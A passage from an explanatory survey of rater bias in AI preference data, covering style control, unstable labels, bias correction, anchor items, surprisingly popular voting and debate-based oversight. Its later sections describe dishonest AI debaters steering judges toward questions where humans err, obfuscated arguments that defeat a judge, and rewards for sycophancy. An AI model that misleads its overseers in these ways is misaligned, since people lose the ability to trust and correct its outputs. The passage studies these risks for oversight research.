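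Arena does not handle rater biases the same way in every case. Its public dataset of past rankings includes the text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. In August 2025 Arena made the version without style control the default for search, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it began to correct for two more biases, which it had found in votes from a new kind of comparison that takes place in the middle of a conversation. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

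Few people would call correcting for an answer's position paternalistic, since people don't want an answer because it is on the left. Length and warmth are harder cases. A leaderboard can show two rankings and let readers choose between them, but a reward model gives each answer a single score, so its developer has to decide whether style should count.

### Asking raters whether they stand by the choice

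One way to decide without relying on the designer's taste is to ask the raters whether they would keep their choice after seeing what drove it.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes another style-adjusted leaderboard, found that users favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI doubts that anyone enjoys waiting and suggests that people may take the delay as a sign of deeper thought. Voters who learned that a slow connection had tipped their decision would probably want to change it. Users also favoured longer answers. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Voters might well stand by this preference because they wanted the extra detail.

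To run the test, researchers would let raters choose as usual and then show them the same two answers with the cue removed or moved to the other side. They would tell the raters how much the cue tends to sway people and ask them which choice should count.

The test needs a comparison group, because a second look changes some minds anyway. If 10% of raters switch after a second look alone and 35% switch when they also get the explanation, the explanation accounts for 25 percentage points. Some of those raters may only be trying to seem unbiased. Researchers could check by giving another group the same explanation about a feature that had no effect in earlier tests. If that group switches just as often, being given an explanation is itself changing people's answers.

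A rater who keeps the choice provides weaker evidence than one who gives it up. In experiments that secretly swapped people's choices, participants sometimes defended choices they had never made.

### Labels with no settled preference behind them

Both arguments depend on the rater having a preference, which haste may hide or a correction may override. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the rater often has none. They order people's responses by how much information about values each contains. At one end are non-attitudes, answers that people give only because somebody asked. The classic evidence is the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to the same political question, given months apart, were only weakly related.

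Constructed preferences are in the middle. People form them on the spot from whatever stands out, and they contain some information but may change with the wording or the setting. Genuine preferences, at the other end, are stable, even when the question is rephrased. Ghafouri and colleagues add a separate category for measurement artifacts, such as a high score from somebody who apparently hadn't read the answer.

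They propose four checks to tell these apart:

- Temporal consistency: does the person give the same item a similar rating on another day? Large swings suggest a non-attitude.
- Framing consistency: does the rating stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't? If not, the preference was probably constructed.
- Order consistency: does the choice survive when the two answers swap places? If it doesn't, the person may not be doing the task properly.
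- Cross-item consistency: does the person take a coherent position across different questions about the same value?

None of these would detect that two people read the instructions differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can still rate consistently.

The researchers applied the first two checks to existing datasets of human ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people scored AI answers, they found 44 cases in which someone had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 89 and then 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether one can bury a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt). Because all 44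 cases were inconsistent, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, 16.7% of paired ratings for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

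Part of the 13-point gap may be arithmetic. Random ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 average about 50, so they lower the average for any prompt that attentive people would rate well above that. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 also has little room to be inconsistent. Harm ratings have no correct answers to check against, so the reversed verdicts are not necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

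Their findings still count against part of the carelessness argument. Inconsistencies remained among annotators who had passed attention checks. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits predicted almost none of the variation, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting a certain type of person. But the study didn't test whether more time, better instructions or training would help.

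The findings are a bigger problem for the charge of paternalism. If a rater had no view about length until two answers of different lengths appeared on the screen, correcting for length doesn't override a settled wish. Ghafouri and colleagues regard preferring A to B in 75% of contexts as a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on. But they object when the choice varies with things the AI shouldn't learn from, such as surface wording or the order of the answers.

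A consistent rater can still be biased, however. Someone who always picks the longer answer would pass the temporal and order checks perfectly. The checks are useful in combination with disclosure, because an explanation of what drove a choice could lead the rater to construct a new preference. Asking again a week later would show whether the revised choice was more stable than the first.

### Questions of fact and questions of taste

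The real-preference argument doesn't apply to the bat-and-ball problem. A rater who picks 10 cents is trying to work out what the ball costs and has got it wrong, so correcting the label applies the rater's own standard. The answer would still be wrong if the rater saw the algebra and insisted on 10 cents, so the rater's endorsement doesn't justify the label.

The same goes for a rater with no settled view. The person who rated the geocaching answer both 89 and 15 may have had no stable opinion of it, but whether one can bury a geocache is a matter of fact.

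By contrast, no calculation shows that a formal letter of condolence is better than a warm one. If raters still prefer the warm letter after learning that its warmth swayed them, and still prefer it a week later, a designer who overrules them is only replacing their taste with another.

Many prompts involve both correctness and preference. A rater may know that the ball costs 5 cents and still choose the 10-cent answer because it is friendlier and better written. If the instructions asked only which answer the rater preferred, that label is accurate, but the reward model receives the same label it would if the rater had made a mistake in algebra. Developers could separate the two by asking which answer is correct and, as a second question, which one the rater would rather read. Where both answers are correct, a tendency to choose the warmer one can then count as a preference, even if the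 same tendency produces errors when the warmer answer is wrong.

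## The view that the bias can be estimated and removed

Once a developer has decided that a leaning among raters is a mistake, one option is to estimate it and subtract it, as one would with a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high. On this view, raters can be biased as long as their bias is stable, so that an estimate from some comparisons holds for the rest.

Estimating and removing the bias is attractive in practice because developers can correct labels they already have, without finding better raters or giving the current ones more time. The size of the error is hard to measure, however, because most preference data contains no items with known correct answers to check the labels against.

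### A choice model with a bias term

The Bradley-Terry model needs only one more term to describe a biased rater:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = r(A) - r(B) + g\,[c(A) - c(B)]$$

Here r is the true quality of an answer, c is 1 if the answer has the cue and 0 otherwise, and g is the strength of the bias. For a cue like length, c can be the number of words in the answer. When both answers have the cue, or neither does, the last term is zero and only quality matters.

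Researchers already fit equations like this one. Li and colleagues did so in their style adjustment for Arena, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses the same method on votes from compar:IA, a similar French site, with a separate term for each feature of presentation. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives each rater a separate g, since some people care more about length than others.

### Why ordinary labels cannot reveal the bias

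Imagine a second researcher who looks at the same labels and thinks the raters have no bias at all. In this researcher's opinion the cue really does make an answer better, so the true quality is r + gc. The predicted log-odds are then

$$[r(A) + g\,c(A)] - [r(B) + g\,c(B)] = r(A) - r(B) + g\,[c(A) - c(B)]$$

which is the same expression as before. For the bat-and-ball pair, the first researcher might think that the answers are worth 0.97 and 0 and that a bias of 0.77 helps the worse one. The second thinks they are worth 0.97 and 0.77. Either way 5 cents leads by 0.20, so both predict that 55% of raters will choose it, and they will agree about every other pair as well, however many labels they collect. Any compromise fits equally well, such as a quality bonus of 0.40 for the cue and a bias of 0.37.

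The disagreement matters a great deal for training. In theory, training that optimally balances an AI's reward against a penalty for drifting from its starting point multiplies the AI's odds of using the cue by $e^{a/\lambda}$, where a is the amount of g that the developer has counted as quality and λ is the strength of the penalty. If a is 0.77, the odds rise nearly fivefold when λ is 0.5 and by a factor of about 2,200 when λ is 0.1.

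Ferrara and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains even when the data records who gave each label. With enough comparisons, the labels do show how raters differ, such as one rater's g exceeding another's by 0.5, provided that a chain of shared comparisons connects the two. But adding the same amount to everyone's g, and subtracting it from the quality of answers with the cue, leaves every prediction unchanged. This shared part of the bias is the harmful one, because the AI isn't told who rated which pair, so it can't copy individual quirks but can copy a leaning that all the raters have in common.

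Arena's regression can produce a definite number for length because it assumes that each AI model has a single strength, however long a particular answer is. Whatever length adds to a model's votes beyond that strength goes into the length term. The number measures how much length sways voters, not whether they are right to be swayed.

### Breaking the tie with known answers

Anchor items, whose correct answers are known independently of the raters, can settle the dispute. The clearest case is a pair in which the intuitive answer is wrong but most raters choose it. If only 40% of raters choose 5 cents over 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem, the second researcher has to say that 10 cents is the better answer, even though simple algebra shows that 5 cents is correct.

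A milder bias is harder to expose. If 55% choose 5 cents, the second researcher can reply that the right answer did win, though narrowly. Comparing accuracy on the question and its congruent twin can still reveal the bias. If correctness is all that counts on these questions, moving the cue can't change which answer is better or by how much, so any difference in accuracy between the twins must be bias. The two accuracies are therefore enough to calculate g.

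An even simpler anchor is a pair of correct answers that differ only in the cue. The answers are equally good by design, so if 68% of raters choose the one with the cue, g is ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. All of these calculations depend on an outside judgment that the cue adds no quality. An answer key can supply that judgment for an arithmetic question about the price of a ball, but it can't determine whether warmth makes a condolence letter better.

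Ferrara and colleagues suggest anchoring on people instead, using a small set of judgments from raters known to be unbiased. The labels already show how raters differ, so knowing one person's g would in principle give everyone else's. But someone would still have to establish that those raters are unbiased, most likely by testing them on questions with known answers.

A similar problem arises in other parts of reward modelling. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that estimate both an answer's average quality and how much opinions of it vary. Comparisons alone can't determine both, but the paper proves that extra data on how likely each answer is to exceed two fixed standards of quality makes this possible.

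Anchor items are useful only if raters have the same bias on the prompts whose labels the developer wants to correct. Suppose g is 0.8 on puzzles but 0.3 on medical questions. Subtracting 0.8 from the medical labels would replace a bias of 0.3 toward the cue with a bias of 0.5 against it. The anchor items therefore have to resemble the prompts being corrected, but often nobody has an answer key for prompts of that kind.

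### Subtracting a fitted cue term

The most direct correction is to estimate r and g together, then train the AI on r alone. Ferrara and colleagues build this into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an AI directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The person running the training names a cue that a program can detect in an answer, such as length or a type of formatting. The bias terms absorb some of the cue's effect on the labels, and the finished AI doesn't include them.

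The correction changes how much the AI learns from each pair. In ordinary DPO, a pair has a weight of 0.5 when the AI does not yet favor either answer. With a g of 0.77, that weight falls to 0.32 if only the chosen answer has the cue, because the bias already explains part of the choice. It rises to 0.68 if only the rejected answer has the cue. Pairs in which both answers have the cue, or neither does, keep their usual weight.

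The labels can't determine the overall level of g, so the developer has to set it. By default, training starts with every g at zero, and the resulting AI uses the cue about as often as it did before it was trained on preferences. The developer can instead choose a target, such as having the cue in half of the answers. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision. Neither approach measures the bias against the truth, and the default preserves any overuse of the cue that the AI already had.

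The method also assumes that the cue adds the same amount to every answer. If raters differ, a single estimate of g can be too small. In a simulation by Ferrara and colleagues in which a third of the raters had the opposite bias, the average bias was 1.13, but the estimate from the pooled choices was only 0.70. The correction applies only to cues that somebody has named, so the effects of other cues stay in the training signal.

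### Rewriting pairs so that the cue stops predicting the label

A reward model relies on length because raters usually preferred the longer answer in its training data. Developers can break that connection without estimating g. For each pair, they add a copy in which the cue, here length, has moved to the other answer, and they keep the original label. In the enlarged dataset, the cue belongs to the preferred answer exactly half the time, so it no longer helps the reward model predict the label.

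The label has to be copied from the original pair, because raters who judged the rewritten pairs afresh would favour the cue again and the reward model would learn the same g. But copying labels also copies mistakes. Suppose a rater picks a friendly 10-cent answer over a curt 5-cent one. The rewritten pair has a curt 10-cent answer and a friendly 5-cent one, and its label still favours 10 cents. The reward model then learns that 10 cents is better whatever the tone.

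The harm from this depends on the mix of pairs. If half are congruent, with 85% of labels correct, and half are incongruent, with 55% correct, then 70% of all labels favour the right answer. The reward model would score the right answer 0.85 higher in log-odds and give the cue no weight, which is close to the true gap of 0.97. But if every pair is incongruent and only 40% of labels are correct, a model trained on the rewritten data would score the wrong answer 0.41 higher. The correction therefore assumes that raters were right more often than not overall, and that rewriting leaves quality unchanged, which is difficult to achieve for a cue like length.

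Developers can also weaken the connection by reweighting the existing training pairs. Wang and colleagues measure how giving a pair more weight would affect the reward model's errors on each type of RM-Bench pair. They use these measurements to choose weights that should reduce the model's reliance on style, then retrain it. RM-Bench serves as the set of anchor items because its right and wrong answers are known.

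### Giving suspect labels less weight

A different approach is to look for the individual labels that a bias probably produced. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use the Linda problem as their example. Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although anyone who fits the first description also fits the second.

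Horter and colleagues have an AI judge estimate the probability D that a choice reflects such a bias. The label's weight is then

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where θ is the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a label with a D of 0.2 has a weight of 0.95 and one with a D of 0.8 has a weight of 0.05. The judge assesses the answer that the rater chose, not just the question. A rater who correctly says that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller therefore keeps nearly full weight, even though the question misleads most people.

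To test the method, the researchers turned multiple-choice questions about cognitive biases into preference pairs and generated the labels themselves, usually with three votes for the biased answer to every one for the correct answer. Reducing all the weights equally would leave the biased side ahead. Suppose each biased label has weight $w_b$ and each correct label has weight $w_c$. The score gap that best fits the weighted labels is

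$$\ln\frac{w_c}{3\,w_b}$$

in favour of the correct answer, which is positive only if $w_c$ is more than three times $w_b$. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the correct answer has 1 unit of support against 1.5, so the reward model still prefers the wrong one. With weights of 1 and 0.2 it has 1 against 0.6, as if 62.5% of raters had chosen correctly. With a 5:1 majority, the ratio would have to be above five. The threshold is the same if w multiplies the score difference inside the Bradley-Terry formula, as in the usual definition of a "rationality" parameter, because each label's pull near a gap of zero is proportional to w.

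This requires an accurate judge. If the developer discards every label the judge flags, and the judge is equally accurate on biased and correct labels, the judge must be right more than 75% of the time to overturn a 3:1 majority of biased labels. If flagged labels keep a tenth of their weight, it must be right more than about 81% of the time. Horter and colleagues found that the method helped little with biases their judge couldn't recognise.

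Using an AI judge also requires anchor items. The researchers chose k and θ on questions with known answers. For the larger of their two datasets, they also used 20 such examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores there. They acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting an AI reinterpret people's stated preferences, and defend doing it only where psychological experiments have already shown that people reason badly.

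### Restricting the reward to named criteria

The corrections described so far let the reward model use any feature of an answer that predicts the label. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, restrict it to a written list of behaviours. They used an AI to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. An AI grader scores each answer on the relevant criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. Their experiments used 89 criteria and estimated the first set of weights from rankings by AI models, though human preferences could also be used.

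Giving each behaviour an explicit weight can limit a bias because an unwanted incentive shows up as a number that developers can change. When Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights to rankings by Google's Gemma 3 12B, sycophancy got a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. They could turn that reward into a penalty without collecting new labels. They also tried a version in which no undesirable behaviour can have a positive weight, even if fitting to the rankings would otherwise produce one.

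Grading sycophancy takes care because an AI can agree with a user without being influenced by the user's opinion. The grader compares the original answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the substance changes, the opinion probably influenced the original answer.

The other way is to leave out the information the reward model would need to learn the bias. One criterion measures whether an AI treats otherwise similar people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefits. Preference labels that favour stereotypical job recommendations then can't directly raise the reward for those recommendations.

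A bias can still affect the reward through a criterion that is correlated with it. For example, a developer might leave length off the list but include thoroughness, which long answers tend to have. The developer also can't directly control behaviours that aren't on the list. For counterintuitive questions, though, the grader is the bigger problem. An accuracy criterion is useful on the bat-and-ball problem only if the grader knows that the ball costs 5 cents, and a grader with the raters' bias would reintroduce the error into the reward.

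### The surprisingly popular vote

All of these corrections need something besides raters' ordinary choices, whether an answer key, a capable judge or a decision about how much the cue should count. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to get extra information from the raters themselves. Each person answers the question and also predicts how other people will answer. The method then selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

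One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% vote yes, and 90% would have done so if Philadelphia really were the capital. Voters know both percentages but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is lower than the average prediction, so "no" does better than predicted and wins with 40% of the vote.

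Weighting votes by confidence can't remove the bias, even if voters are perfectly rational. Prelec and colleagues show this with two questions that have identical votes and confidence but opposite correct answers. One question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
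| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two cases. The predictions differ because voters have different background beliefs about the two cities and so expect different results.

Frederick's data suggest that this method could work on the bat-and-ball problem. In effect, people who answered 10 cents expected 92% of others to do the same, while those who answered 5 cents expected only 38% to get it wrong. If 60% of raters chose 10 cents, the average prediction for that answer would be about 70%, so the method would select 5 cents. It would fail only if more than about 83% chose 10 cents. This assumes that everybody gives one of the two answers and that raters comparing two written answers would make similar predictions.

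Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The errors in pricing artworks resemble a directional bias in preference labels, because people tend to guess low. The average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

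Sometimes raters have no idea what others will say. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurelien Baillon points out that if everyone predicts an even split, the method returns the majority answer. This nearly happened with the general knowledge questions, which Prelec and colleagues gave to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. For 81% of those questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, and the method reduced errors by only 14%, compared with 48% for state capitals.

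The method also works only if the people who know the right answer realise that others will get it wrong. Suppose 60% of raters choose the wrong answer and everyone expects 90% of people to agree with them. The average prediction for the wrong answer is then 58%, which is below its actual 60%, so the method treats it as surprisingly popular and selects it. This could easily happen with a cue like length. Many people know that Philadelphia is easily mistaken for the capital of Pennsylvania, but a rater who recognises that a long answer is wrong may not suspect that other raters are swayed by its length. The method also fails if the evidence available to raters is misleading, or if raters lie about their predictions to help an answer they favour.

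The theory is more complicated when there are more than two possible answers. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) constructs a case in which the most surprisingly popular answer is wrong. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to rankings, like those the InstructGPT contractors supplied, but *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) notes that researchers don't yet fully understand when it recovers the true order. Preference pairs avoid this problem because they have only two options. Each pair still needs a fair number of raters, so using the method on a whole training set would be expensive. A developer could instead use it to settle a few hundred pairs and treat the results as provisional anchor items.

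### Modelling how raters decide

A single g is a crude description of a person. Some researchers have tried to model the process that leads to a choice, hoping to infer from it what the person wants. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated agents that moved around a grid to reach rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, some misjudged risk and some gave in to nearby temptations. The researchers trained a neural network to learn both how an agent planned and what it was trying to reach.

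This has the same ambiguity as preference labels, in a more extreme form. An agent that perfectly pursues a goal behaves exactly like one that perfectly avoids the opposite goal, and a general impossibility theorem covers such cases. When Shah and colleagues trained the network on both tasks at once with no further assumptions, the goals it inferred were almost worthless. One of their solutions used the equivalent of anchor items. They first trained the network on 7,000 cases with known goals, from which it learned the agent's planning habits, and then used it to infer the goal in 1,000 others.

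Planning towards those inferred goals earned about 90% of the maximum reward on average, compared with 80% for the better of two standard assumptions about how agents plan. But the network was an imprecise planner. For agents with no bias, an exact model of their planning earned 98% and the learned model 87%. Shah and colleagues also warn that they assumed the same bias in every task, which is doubtful for people, and that they used no human data.

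*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) models what raters believe, on the premise that people rate what they think the AI did. If a rater approves of an answer in the false belief that the AI checked its sources, the approval should count in favour of checking sources, not of that answer. Even an exact model of the rater's beliefs can leave some ambiguity about what the rater values.

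*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) examines raters' beliefs about what an AI can do. For example, a short road along a cliff is a good route only for a skilled driver. A rater who overestimates a self-driving car's skill may prefer that road and train the car to take it, and the car may then drive off the cliff. In the paper's model, raters choose according to how well they think the car would drive afterwards, and the harm from a false belief is limited by how far that belief is from the most useful one.

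Dandekar and colleagues tested whether raters' beliefs about how an AI behaves affect their choices. They showed people a video of a car driving either well or badly, then asked them to compare 15 pairs of clips that showed faster or more cautious driving. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the bad driving favoured caution more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis included only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters how the AI actually behaves before asking them to judge it. They don't propose estimating each rater's beliefs and subtracting their effect.

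## The view that raters need help rather than correction

Like Dandekar and colleagues, some researchers would rather improve what raters know than adjust their labels afterwards. They argue that correction fails on the hardest questions, where developers most need it, because the labels may contain little information about the truth and nobody has the answers needed to measure the bias.

Suppose raters choose correctly on 68% of congruent pairs and 32% of incongruent ones. The log-odds are 0.75 and −0.75, so g is 0.75 and q is zero. A developer who knew g exactly could subtract it, but the corrected scores would rate the right and wrong answers equally, because these raters followed the cue and had no idea which answer was right. An explanation of why the appealing answer is wrong might have helped them.

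### Separating what people want from how they err

A broader objection is that behaviour alone can't show which part of it is a bias. Ferrara and colleagues proved this for preference pairs, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proved it for behaviour of any kind. The paper describes a person using a reward function R, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which contains all the person's biases and turns those values into behaviour. An observer who sees only the behaviour, p(R), has to infer both R and p.

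The observer can't do this, because any reward function R fits the observed behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores R and produces that behaviour. More observation doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. An AI that acts on its guess about R risks doing badly, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

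One might hope to reject such planners as contrived, since scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and contrived explanations turn out to be short. Here are four explanations of a rater who picks 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem:

| How the rater chooses | Value of picking 10 cents | Value of picking 5 cents |
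|---|---|---|
| Always picks the highest value | 1 | 0 |
| Always picks the lowest value | −1 | 0 |
| Ignores values and picks 10 cents | 0 | 0 |
| Wants the highest value but trusts a first intuition | 0 | 1 |

All four explanations predict the same choice. The first two show the problem most clearly, because a perfect maximiser of R behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of −R. Adding two minus signs turns a program for one into a program for the other, so a preference for short programs gives almost no basis for choosing between them, even though they imply opposite things about what the rater wants. The last explanation, which most people would accept, also has a counterpart that predicts the same behaviour from the opposite preferences.

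Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the contrived ones, because it would have to include details such as exactly how much an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. This is open to doubt, because a long explanation could still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

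Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want takes "normative assumptions", assumptions about people's goals or about good reasoning that can't be learned from observation. People make them constantly, and often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Assuming that people don't pursue the opposite of what they want rules out the minimiser. Assuming that a rater asked for the price of the ball wants the correct price rules out the maximiser in the first row, and every anchor item relies on a similar assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would suffice. So the theorem doesn't rule out correcting a bias, provided that developers can justify the assumptions for the prompts they care about.

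### Applying a bias estimate where nobody knows the answer

A developer who measures the bias g on puzzles with known answers and subtracts it from labels on research proposals assumes that the bias carries over from one to the other. The transfer problem is that checking this assumption would require knowing which proposals are better.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe. They suggest comparing human judgments with known answers in fields like mathematics, but warn that the results may not generalise to fields without known answers. Researchers could check for familiar biases there, but might miss unfamiliar ones. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell are slightly more hopeful. Expertise often fails to carry over from one subject to another, but they think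 the ability to evaluate arguments might.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) proposes two kinds of test question that resemble real use more closely than puzzles do. One kind is easy for an expert to judge but hard for the rater. The other comes from research completed after the AI's training data ends, so the answer is known but the AI hasn't seen it.

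An answer key written by experts contains their errors. Bowkis and colleagues themselves mention the aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed light waves travelled through. A rater who doubted the aether would have been wrong according to an answer key from that period. Completed research avoids some of these errors, but it consists of problems that somebody managed to solve, which may be easier to judge than unsolved ones.

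Training can also make an estimate out of date. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when an AI learns from human approval, its remaining errors tend to be the ones people are least likely to catch. So a value of g measured on an early model's answers may be too low for a later model's answers. The developer can measure g again, but only on questions with known answers.

### Changing the question the rater answers

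The alternative is to give the rater an easier question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that raters judge an argument between two AI systems. Both systems see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The rater decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The two may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, the AI can answer questions without holding a debate.

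In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, and a rater who likes warm weather would pick Bali. Alice then says that the rater's passport won't arrive in time, which favours Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which favours Bali again. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the rater's mind. The rater only has to judge the points Alice and Bob raise, without having to think of the passport problem unaided.

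The proposal works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the bat-and-ball problem, a debater defending 5 cents can point out that a 10-cent ball gives the wrong total. The rater only has to check the addition, and the other debater has no good reply. Subtracting g from the label would have left the rater just as confused.

Debate could also settle questions whose answers would take a rater far too long to check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. Bob asks how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of her two new figures must be wrong, and Bob picks that half. Alice then has to split it again. After 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the rater checks whether it is prime. The rater has done 20 additions and one check instead of a million checks.

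Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge who can only check an answer directly can handle the class of problems called NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which is believed to be far larger and includes perfect play in many board games. But the judge in the proof is a computer program that always evaluates the final step correctly.

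### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The debate about primes works because Bob can tell which half is wrong. Suppose instead that Alice claims a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that she is wrong, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, so Alice wins. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It first came up in debates between people.

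*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He assigns a probability to each of Alice's claims, and she has to pick a probability that is too high or too low. Suppose she makes 100 claims, one of them is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true claim, for which Bob is off by one percentage point. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains almost nothing.

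The drawback is that some honest arguments also fail. An argument has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims can't change the conclusion much. For example, the claim that most studies favour a drug is stable when two-thirds of them do. If the probability that each study is sound shifts by 0.1 percentage points, the probability of the conclusion shifts by at most 0.4 points. For a proof that fails if any of its 100 steps fails, the same change in each step could shift the probability of the conclusion by 10 points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the paper in July 2026 to correct an error in the main theorem caused by their earlier definition of stability.

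In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, recorded in June 2026, Irving said that the field still has no good solution to obfuscated arguments. No one can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that methods of this kind would work on superhuman AI. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026, presents another protocol with a limit on how sensitive an argument can be. In both protocols a human judges the last step, and the guarantees assume that judgment is correct, so they don't cover a rater who is consistently wrong about it.

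### Allowing for human errors in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, addresses that case. Irving, who was then chief scientist at AISI, starts from a debate that would be safe if human answers had no errors, or perhaps only random ones. The proposal then allows for systematic errors without estimating their direction. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones:

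$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[\text{the human answer to } x \text{ is wrong}] \le \epsilon$$

Here μ describes how often each question comes up. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may mark a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 2%, so Bob can mark 20. If Alice's claim is false and her case relies on human mistakes, Bob can mark every question that people get wrong and supply the right answers. If her claim is true, he can use his marks to overrule correct answers, so her case must hold without any 20 of them. It will fail if it rests on one question but succeed if it has 30 separate grounds, each sufficient by itself. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if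 some argument for her claim is robust to errors on a fraction ε of questions.

The advantage is that nobody has to know g, or even the direction of the raters' bias. But the errors have to be rare. If a preference for long answers makes raters wrong on 30% of questions, ε must be at least 0.3, and few arguments would still hold with ε that large.

The choice of μ also matters because people may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer almost every debate into that 1%. Suppose a rater would be right on 95% of possible final questions and a dishonest debater can choose freely among 50 of them. If the rater's errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 will fool the rater, though an honest opponent can try to keep the debate from reaching such a question.

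Developers could measure how often people err on the questions that debates reach. The proposal would still assume that people are rarely wrong on those questions, and Irving warns that these questions could be very different from ordinary ones.

There is also a practical problem, because Bob's list of marked questions would be too long to write down. Irving suggests replacing it with a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff:

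1. After Bob sees the main question, the developers save a copy of him as Cliff.
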